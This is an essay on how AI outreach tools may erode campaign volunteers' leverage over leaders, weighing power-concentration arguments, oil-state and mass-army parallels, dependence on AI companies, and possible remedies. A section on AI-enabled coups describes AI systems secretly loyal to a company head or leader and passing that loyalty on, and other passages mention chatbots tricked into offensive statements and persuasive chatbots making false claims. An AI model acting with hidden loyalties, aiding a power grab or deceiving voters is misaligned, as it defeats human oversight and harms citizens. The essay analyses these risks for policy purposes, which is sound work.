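Some companies that sell texting software for volunteers refuse to automate the replies. Josh Justice of Peerly told NPR that he did not think using generative AI to talk to voters was ethical. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, worried that people could trick a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both firms would lose business if AI replaced volunteer texters, but their concerns have some support, because the most persuasive chatbots in the experiments made many false claims.

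Nobody knows how many campaigns used AI texting in the midterms. Vendors told NPR that their customers preferred not to be named, partly because they were unsure how the public would react. Experiments suggest that voters do dislike AI outreach.

### Doors

Democratic campaigns and allied groups knocked on 217.3 million doors in the 2026 election cycle and had 42.8 million conversations, according to figures from NGP VAN, which makes the MiniVAN canvassing app. The figures appear in Greenwood's *Q&A* (2026) with the company's general manager, Chelsea Peterson Thompson. At 40 doors a shift, the work took about 5.4 million shifts. Some of the canvassers were probably paid, and NGP VAN has a product to sell, but the total is so large that, even allowing for both, people still did a great deal of canvassing.

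If each of Convos's 50 or so campaigns had as many AI conversations as the Wisconsin committee, the total would be about 500,000, or a little over 1 per cent of the number that Democrats had at the door. Other firms also sell AI texting, so the true total may be several times higher and still be small compared with canvassing.

NGP VAN automated part of "turf cutting", dividing a map into canvassing routes that one person can walk, because campaigns had spent so many hours on it in 2024. Peterson Thompson estimated that this and similar changes saved the company's customers tens of thousands of hours in total. Most of the time saved was that of organisers, whom campaigns often pay.

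In the California governor's race, one campaign appointed an AI director and asked volunteers with technical skills to build a canvassing app. They finished it in weeks, according to Higher Ground Labs, and more than 200 people used it to visit over 14,000 doors. That is only about 70 doors each, or less than two shifts. But AI also created a new kind of volunteer work here, since a few volunteers could build something that a campaign would once have had to buy.

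If such tools eventually let each canvasser visit more doors, the effect on volunteers' leverage would be mixed. The leader would lose more votes for each volunteer who stayed home, but she would need fewer people to cover the same streets and could more easily do without those who objected to her policies.

### Recruiting volunteers and keeping them

AI has helped campaigns manage volunteers more than it has replaced the people who manage them. KSL reported that Zohran Mamdani's campaign in New York used chatbots to organise its volunteers and attract social media influencers. Britain's Public and Commercial Services Union has also used AI to let its representatives rehearse recruitment conversations, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*.

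Another tool from the California primary could make volunteers harder to replace, because it helps them contact people they know. A friend's text seems to work better than a stranger's, and software cannot take the friend's place. Supporters of one candidate for governor used the tool to share campaign material with their friends. Higher Ground Labs reported that AI translated the material, so a supporter could draft a message in English and send it on WhatsApp to a friend in Hindi.

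Higher Ground Labs also described an organisation whose supporters apply for membership, discuss issues with a customised AI and receive personal updates from it. The software does part of an organiser's job. This could weaken volunteers even if they make as many calls as before, because they have to find one another to put pressure on a leader, as Obama's supporters did when they formed a protest group on his website in 2008. Members who mostly talk to a chatbot have fewer chances to do that, unless the platform also lets them talk among themselves. There is no evidence yet on whether volunteers are being weakened in this way.

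### Telling headquarters what voters think

Volunteers used to be one of the main ways campaigns learned what voters were saying, and AI texting now does part of that job. Suppose a text asks a voter what worries her most, and she replies that her electricity bill has doubled. The AI answers with the candidate's position, using campaign-approved material, and stores her reply. Staff can then see how many people mentioned electricity bills that week and use that to write the next message. Carroll told KSL that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations.

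AI is also changing what campaigns learn from canvassers. Volunteers mostly recorded conversations as codes, which left out nearly everything the voter said. MiniVAN now lets them speak a note into the phone after each conversation, and the note goes straight to the campaign. Anchor Change described an AI agent, still in development in spring 2026, that would transcribe the note, label the issues the voter raised and draft a follow-up text in the candidate's voice.

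Axios reports that some Republican campaigns use a platform called Aaru to poll simulated voters instead of real ones about a policy or an advertisement. Strategists who have used it told Axios that it is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling.

A campaign or its supplier can keep what a voter typed in October and use it in the next election, whereas much of what a volunteer remembers is lost when she stops canvassing. Javaid (2026) reported in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help campaigns aim future advertisements at very specific audiences.

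This matters for accountability because volunteers gave leaders information as part of their contribution, as in Dewan and Myatt's game. A leader can now get some information about the public from reports of AI conversations, so she has less reason to consult activists. These reports may be better in some respects, because the software records every reply in full, while a nervous volunteer might hide bad news from her.

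The few people who talk with the AI may be unusual. Staff also choose what the AI asks and how to group the answers, so an unexpected complaint could be lost in a category called "other".

A canvasser who hears the same complaint all weekend can raise it on Sunday evening and refuse to go out again until the candidate deals with it. If it arrives in a weekly summary instead, nobody stops work when the candidate ignores it. The candidate still has a reason to respond, because the voters who complained can vote against her, but she no longer has to satisfy the canvassers who would have passed the complaint on.

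### Rules on calls, texts and disclosure

American law treats AI phone calls much more strictly than AI texts, which probably helps explain why texting spread first. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a copy of Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. It later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

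Under that law a campaign needs a person's consent before it calls their mobile phone with an artificial voice. It may make up to three such calls to a landline in any 30 days without consent if it identifies itself and offers a way to opt out. However, roughly three-quarters of American adults live in homes without a landline. A volunteer who dials a mobile number by hand needs no consent. The rule therefore protects volunteers who phone voters much as Britain's ban on paid canvassers protects volunteers who knock on doors.

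This protection may not last, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial courts do not have to follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could now conclude that the law does not cover an AI conversation.

The same law restricts texts only if a campaign sends them with an automatic dialling system. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns text people from lists of registered voters, so the restriction doesn't apply to most of their messages.

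No federal rule requires a campaign to disclose that an AI is writing its texts. In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI because it concluded that its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" was enough, according to a 2026 article in the Times News. North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reported, and New Jersey was considering its own rule.

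Most state laws on AI in campaigns do not cover conversations with voters. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 21 states have no law on AI in campaigns. Most of the others only require a label on ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and many of these laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election.

Few campaigns consistently disclose their use of AI when the law doesn't require it. In the Anchor Change survey, only 12 per cent of the professionals who used AI for voter-facing material always disclosed it. In a separate poll of 1,010 likely voters, 78 per cent said disclosure was at least somewhat important to them.

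Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems for talking to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The rule covers phone calls and texts in every member state, and it applies to political parties' chatbots as well as commercial ones.

The Act also treats office work and voter contact differently. It classes AI intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which will bring duties such as human oversight and record-keeping, though these had not taken effect by the end of 2026. It exempts tools that help organise a campaign if voters are not directly exposed to their output. The extra duties would therefore apply to AI calls urging people to vote for a candidate, but not to software that plans canvassing routes.

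Two other sets of European rules make it harder to contact voters automatically. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to carry a label naming who paid for them, and advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided directly and agreed to have used for that purpose. Automated marketing calls require prior consent, though countries differ on whether a party's appeal for votes counts as marketing.

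Britain, which is outside the EU, does treat such appeals as marketing, so a party needs consent to make automated calls there. A volunteer can call any number that is not on the register of people who have opted out of marketing calls. British courts do not appear to have decided whether the ban on paid canvassers applies to a company that charges a candidate for AI conversations.

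## From campaigns to concentrated power: the arguments on both sides

Election campaigns, like many large undertakings, depend on people who can refuse to help. Some researchers argue that this dependence has always limited what powerful people can do, and that AI could remove the limit in armies and governments as well as in campaigns. Critics reply that cheap AI labour also helps challengers, that voters still choose their leaders, and that activists never represented the public.

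### Projects that need many people

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, sets out the wider argument in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. She argues that leaders of such projects have to convince their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable, and that with an AI workforce they would not have to. Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor counted more than 100,000 volunteers, close to the Manhattan Project's headcount, though each volunteer gave far less time.

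In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar explained why AI would let money buy more power than it does now. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find willing people with the right skills. Organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and a country cannot quickly produce more adults. Adding another copy of an AI system takes only money and computing power, although computing power can also run short. Elon Musk ran into the limits of relying on people in 2024, when some of the canvassers he paid for faked their visits.

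Hadshar does not expect countries such as the United States to abolish elections. In her scenario, small groups within parties choose the candidates, with help from biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment. Geert Wilders already picks his party's candidates himself, but American primary voters choose their nominees, so anyone trying to control nominations there would have to influence who runs and what voters hear about the candidates.

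She also said that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Her larger fear depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar applied the argument to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone planning a coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate. A head of state could do without them by having military AI systems trained to obey him personally. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and they would pass this loyalty on to the systems they helped build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies today. But Hadshar pointed out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed they had already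 won.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that doesn't depend on anyone plotting to seize power. They argue that states and economies serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without people. They suspect that the second reason may matter more, though it is hard to notice because it has always been there. Competition pushes leaders to replace people with AI, since those who hold back lose to those who don't. Ace Parsi, who disliked AI but used it to text voters in West Virginia, felt a mild form of this pressure.

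Campaign volunteering is part of an election, the most deliberate check citizens have on leaders, but a volunteer has leverage because the leader needs her work.

### What soldiers, officials and taxpayers can refuse

Volunteers can do leaders less harm than the other groups in these arguments, but refusing also costs them less.

| Group | What they can withhold | What refusing may cost them | What the leader may lose |
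|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Unpaid campaign work | Some influence and company | Votes at the next election |
| Soldiers and police | Force | Dismissal or prison | Power, sometimes within days |
| Officials | Carrying out decisions | Their job | The policy, or months of delay |
| Taxpayers | Money | Fines or prison | The means to pay everybody else |

A president does not lose power the day canvassers stay home. Their absence matters only if the next election is close, and it doesn't matter at all to a ruler who holds no real elections. But volunteers can stop without risking a court martial, so their threat to stop is easier to believe than a soldier's.

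Volunteers help decide who takes office, whereas soldiers and officials restrain someone who already holds it. A candidate with few willing volunteers has had to raise enough money to make up for the lack of help. This need for volunteers or money has been a crude test of support, and cheap AI would make it easier to pass.

AI will probably replace volunteers before it replaces soldiers. A campaign can start using an AI texting service within days. Armed forces often adopt new technology slowly because existing suppliers and sceptical officers resist it, as Zershaaneh Qureshi noted in an interview with Hadshar. Hadshar said this worried her more, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might move slowly for years and then rush when a rival state did.

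Citizens would still have other ways to resist a government. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification, in which jurors who believe a defendant broke the law acquit anyway because they think the law or the prosecution is wrong. None of these depends on campaign work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could eventually let a state stop protests before they grow, but that loss would be separate from any change in campaigns.

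### Oil states

Rentier states live on income from oil or another resource and need little tax from their people. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how governments behave when they depend less on citizens. People who pay no tax take less part in politics, they argue, and the rulers can spend the resource income on keeping the elite and the army loyal. The same might happen elsewhere if AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue. Hadshar used the usual name for this idea, "the intelligence curse".

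Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the damage began only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept far more of the profit.

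If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who receives the money. AI profits now go to companies, so the nearest equivalent of an oil-rich ruler may be the head of an AI company. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing those companies would resemble an oil state more closely.

Norway is the usual counterexample, because it has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy. Hadshar gave two possible explanations. One is that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which would be good news for today's democracies. The other is that it depends on oil less than the countries that suffer from it. She put oil at about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Official figures give the same order but differ from some of her numbers.

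| Country | Share Hadshar gave | Share in official figures |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 30% | About 20% of all government revenue in 2025, or about 25% of central government revenue |
| Gulf states | 70% | From about 60% in Saudi Arabia to nearly 90% in Kuwait |
| Equatorial Guinea | 90% | 81% in 2024, with about 75% projected for 2026 |

The Norwegian shares are rough estimates. The Norwegian government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's net cash flow from petroleum at about 664 billion kroner in 2025. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports public spending of 2,692 billion that year and a surplus of more than a tenth of GDP, which implies total revenue of about 3,200 billion. Its *Central government revenue and expenditure* puts central government revenue at 644 billion in the second quarter. If the other quarters were similar, petroleum supplied about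 a quarter of the central government's revenue.

Norway also earns interest and dividends on a fund built from past oil money. The fund held about 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). Counting those earnings as oil money would raise the share, possibly to 30 per cent or more.

The Norwegian state still needs its taxpayers, so its experience cannot show what would happen to a democracy that stopped needing them. Taxes and social contributions, excluding petroleum taxes, came to just over 40 per cent of mainland GDP in 2025, more than two and a half times the oil cash flow.

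Venezuela comes closer. It held competitive elections for four decades after 1958, even though oil often supplied more than half of the state's revenue. Its democracy then collapsed under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. This suggests that institutions can survive heavy dependence on a resource for a long time, but perhaps not indefinitely.

Equatorial Guinea may soon provide a test in the other direction, because its wells are running down. The projections in the IMF's *Republic of Equatorial Guinea Third Review Under the Staff-Monitored Program* (2026) imply that oil and gas will supply only 57 per cent of revenue by 2030, while other revenue roughly doubles. If rulers listen to the people who fund them, the government should start conceding more to its taxpayers. Any concession would be easy to notice, because Teodoro Obiang has ruled since a coup in 1979.

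### Mass armies and the vote

Mass armies are a better parallel to campaign volunteers than oil states are, because governments came to need millions of soldiers and later stopped needing them, while oil states mostly never needed their people's taxes. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made very large armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth.

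Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive partly because they needed people to fight and pay taxes. Britain's experience fits his argument. When it introduced conscription in 1916, only about 60 per cent of men could vote, and many soldiers had lost the vote because they had been away from home too long. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, servicemen from the age of 19, and most women over 30. The same law took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

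In other countries, the link between mass armies and voting rights is weaker. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, but until 1918 it gave rich taxpayers far more voting power than poor ones. Most black Americans in the South could not vote until 1965, although many had fought in both world wars. New Zealand enfranchised women in 1893 without a mass army. A ruler who needs people can also try to make them obedient instead of giving them rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan when they describe public education as a response to the state's need for its citizens, but her study found that many states expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach obedience.

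Rights that people did win this way outlasted the need. Britain stopped conscripting in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone when it did. The United States had lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam, and the age is still 18.

Policies have been less durable. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argued that governments taxed the rich most heavily during and after the world wars, to compensate for the sacrifices of those who fought. Once mass warfare ended, this case for taxing the rich became less persuasive, and top tax rates eventually fell. Other causes may have contributed, such as easier movement of capital between countries.

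Strom expected the same of activists' rights in party rules. If campaigns follow the same path as armies, members will keep their votes on leaders and candidates but lose the informal influence that came from being useful.

### Cheap labour for challengers

The case so far assumes that AI helps leaders more than the people who want to replace them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues argue in *Agentic Inequality* (2026) that it could favor either side. AI agents could draft policy proposals and manage campaigns for groups that could never afford professional staff. They could also help people claim benefits and challenge official decisions. Hadshar's profile lists similar possibilities, including competition that keeps good models cheap and AI that makes direct democracy easier by collecting and combining people's preferences.

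Cheaper conversations could help a poor candidate. Suppose a district has 50,000 voters worth talking to, and one candidate has $20,000 while the other has $1 million. At $2 a conversation, roughly what a paid canvasser costs, the poorer candidate can afford 10,000 conversations and the richer one 500,000. If the price falls to 10 cents, the poorer candidate can afford 200,000, or four for every voter. The richer one can afford 10 million, but nobody will talk to the same campaign 200 times, so having fifty times as much money now gives that candidate hardly any advantage in conversations.

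The price has not fallen that far, because campaigns still have to pay for voters' attention. When it does fall, rich candidates will look for other things to buy. Sharp and colleagues argue that users can be unequal in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. The most capable models usually cost more, and well-funded groups could use large numbers of agents to flood a public consultation or produce personalised propaganda. Agents may also bargain and compete directly with each other, so a slightly better one could win repeatedly.

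More agents do not always help, though. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that near-identical agents soon duplicate each other's work, and that several cheaper agents with different roles can outperform a single better one. The persuasion experiments suggest that small free models are already good enough to persuade voters.

Volunteers also helped poor candidates, but only those whom people wanted to help. Mamdani overcame his opponent's wealthy super PAC because tens of thousands of people were willing to work for him. His opponent could not buy that kind of support, but AI would have let him buy some of its practical benefits. Cheap AI therefore helps poor candidates against rich ones, and candidates with few committed supporters against those with many. A poor candidate with a large following gains from the first effect and loses from the second, whereas a rich candidate with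 no following mostly gains.

### Voters and unrepresentative activists

A leader in a democracy still has to win votes, whoever does the campaigning. Qureshi pressed this point on Hadshar, arguing that retired and unemployed people produce little for the economy, yet they keep the vote and governments still look after their interests. Qureshi also doubted that people would accept losing rights that earlier generations spent decades fighting for.

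A group can get a great deal out of politicians without doing any work for them. Few British pensioners can strike, but many vote, and since 2011 governments have mostly kept a promise to raise the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent.

Hadshar agreed that values matter and that Americans are unlikely to lose the vote. But she noted that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and thought that AI-written material could change people's beliefs quickly and unpredictably. She also did not want people's rights to depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the AI. People with jobs can strike if a government abuses them, while people who live on state payments cannot. Pensioners' influence does not show that a whole population without jobs would have influence too, because other people's work still pays for pensions.

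Even so, the opposing case is strong where elections are fair. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting it also has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. A prime minister who wins with AI callers can lose the next election to a rival with the same software. The loss of volunteers would become a lasting loss of control only if something else also went wrong, such as rivals being unable to get comparable AI or voters being unable to find out what the government was doing.

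Critics add that activists were never representative of the public, as May's law holds and the survey of Obama's 2012 campaign workers suggests. A leader who no longer needs activists may move closer to the public's views.

But volunteers can be a useful check without being representative of the public, just as soldiers can when they refuse to fire on a crowd. On this view, volunteers matter most when a leader wants help with something that most people would find abhorrent, such as overturning an election. There is reason to doubt that they would refuse. In survey experiments published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of American voters would desert their own party's candidate for undemocratic behaviour. Activists are usually more partisan than other voters, so they may be even less willing to do so. However, an activist can stop canvassing without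 directly helping the other side, which is a smaller step than changing her vote.

### A new dependence on AI companies

A campaign that replaces volunteers with AI depends on the companies that supply it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) includes a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through direct software connections. Any one of these companies could damage a campaign with a single decision, whereas thousands of canvassers would have to act together to do the same.

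In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. A super PAC supporting Phillips had paid for the chatbot. OpenAI suspended the developer because its rules banned both impersonating candidates and using its tools for political campaigning. Anthropic also used to forbid all campaign material. In August 2025 it began allowing ordinary political content, but it still banned deception and the targeting of voters.

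Companies do not seem to enforce such rules strictly. OpenAI's policy still banned political campaigning in October 2025, yet dozens of congressional candidates have reported paying for its subscriptions. They may have used them only for office work that the company does not count as campaigning.

These rules can stop a candidate from doing something harmful, as volunteers sometimes could. But volunteers have at least chosen to support the candidate and her party, while an AI company answers mainly to its owners, customers and regulators. A ban on using AI for campaigning can also favour an incumbent with a large staff over a challenger who hoped to use AI in place of staff. A company that wanted a favour from the next government could apply its rules more strictly to one side, and voters might never notice.

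Campaigns can avoid some of this by running a freely available model on their own computers, where no company can switch it off. Sharp and colleagues point out that this takes computing power and technical skill, so it is easier for well-funded users. The two engineers who built software for a congressional campaign in California show that a small team can sometimes manage it.

### What could replace the check

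Party members can hold leaders to account without doing any campaign work if the law gives them rights. Germany's constitution has required parties to organise themselves democratically since 1949, and a 1967 law sets out the details. In 2015, members of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany used these rights at a party congress to vote out Bernd Lucke, one of the party's founders. He left the party, which became more radical. The members had held a leader to account, but they had also moved the party further from the average voter, as May would have expected.

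German law also has a gap, because parties may reject individual applicants without giving a reason. Sahra Wagenknecht founded a left-wing populist party in January 2024 and admitted members slowly to keep control of it. That June it won 6.2 per cent of the German vote in the European election with fewer than 1,000 members. The Dutch bill against parties without members could leave a similar gap unless it also limited a leader's power to turn people away.

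In Hadshar's scenario a few people choose the candidates, so nomination rules address it more directly. German law requires party members or their delegates to choose parliamentary candidates by secret ballot, and courts can enforce this. In 1993 Hamburg's constitutional court annulled the 1991 state election because the Christian Democrats had selected their candidates undemocratically. Markus Wegner, a dissident party member, had brought the complaint, and he achieved more in court than he could have by refusing to canvass. The city voted again, and a new party he had founded won seats.

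Letting more people vote on leaders is less reliable. The comparative studies disagree about whether it weakens or strengthens leaders, and AI persuasion could sway the vote.

Governments could instead try to keep campaigns dependent on people. Britain already forbids paid canvassing, and Parliament could make clear that the ban covers AI conversations. Congress would find this harder, because the US Supreme Court might see a ban on AI callers as a restriction on political speech. In 1988 it struck down a Colorado ban on paying people to collect petition signatures on that ground. However, the existing rules on artificial voices in phone calls have lasted since 1991.

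Spending limits would stop rich candidates from buying unlimited AI labour, and reasonable evidence suggests that they make elections more open. Eric Avis and colleagues studied Brazil's 2016 local elections, in which some towns had stricter limits than others. They found that stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made mayors less likely to be re-elected. Alexander Fouirnaies examined British parliamentary elections from 1885 to 2019 and found that higher limits reduced the number of candidates and helped incumbents. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that mandatory limits are unconstitutional, so American candidates can only accept limits voluntarily, usually in return for public money.

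A spending limit does less to keep volunteers necessary as AI gets cheaper. In the hypothetical district, $20,000 bought 10,000 conversations at the old price and 200,000 at the new one. Legislators would have to lower the limit as prices fell, or limit the number of automated contacts instead.

Wide access to AI would help citizens' groups keep up with leaders. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", a proposal to entitle every citizen to a useful AI agent, which a government could either provide itself or subsidise from private companies. They warn that relying on a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition, which would deepen the dependence on AI companies. There is no evidence yet on whether such a scheme would make citizens politically stronger.

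Others would change how governments tax AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on the text that AI models process, collected where people use the models. They want it adopted before governments lose their reason to serve citizens. The tax would replace revenue that governments lose when fewer people work, but it could also make them depend on AI much as oil states depend on oil. Charging only final consumers, as Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest, would at least keep some of the revenue tied to what ordinary people can afford to buy.

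A 10 per cent tax on computing would do almost nothing for volunteers. Computing cost about 5 cents per conversation in the chatbot study, so the tax would add half a cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and recommend that developers and governments set rules to ensure this and test systems for secret loyalties. Similar rules for campaigns could require an AI caller to refuse to give voters a false polling date, even if the candidate ordered it, just as a decent volunteer would refuse to break the law. But the AI would still make its calls after the candidate dropped a promise on child care, when a human volunteer might have stayed at home.
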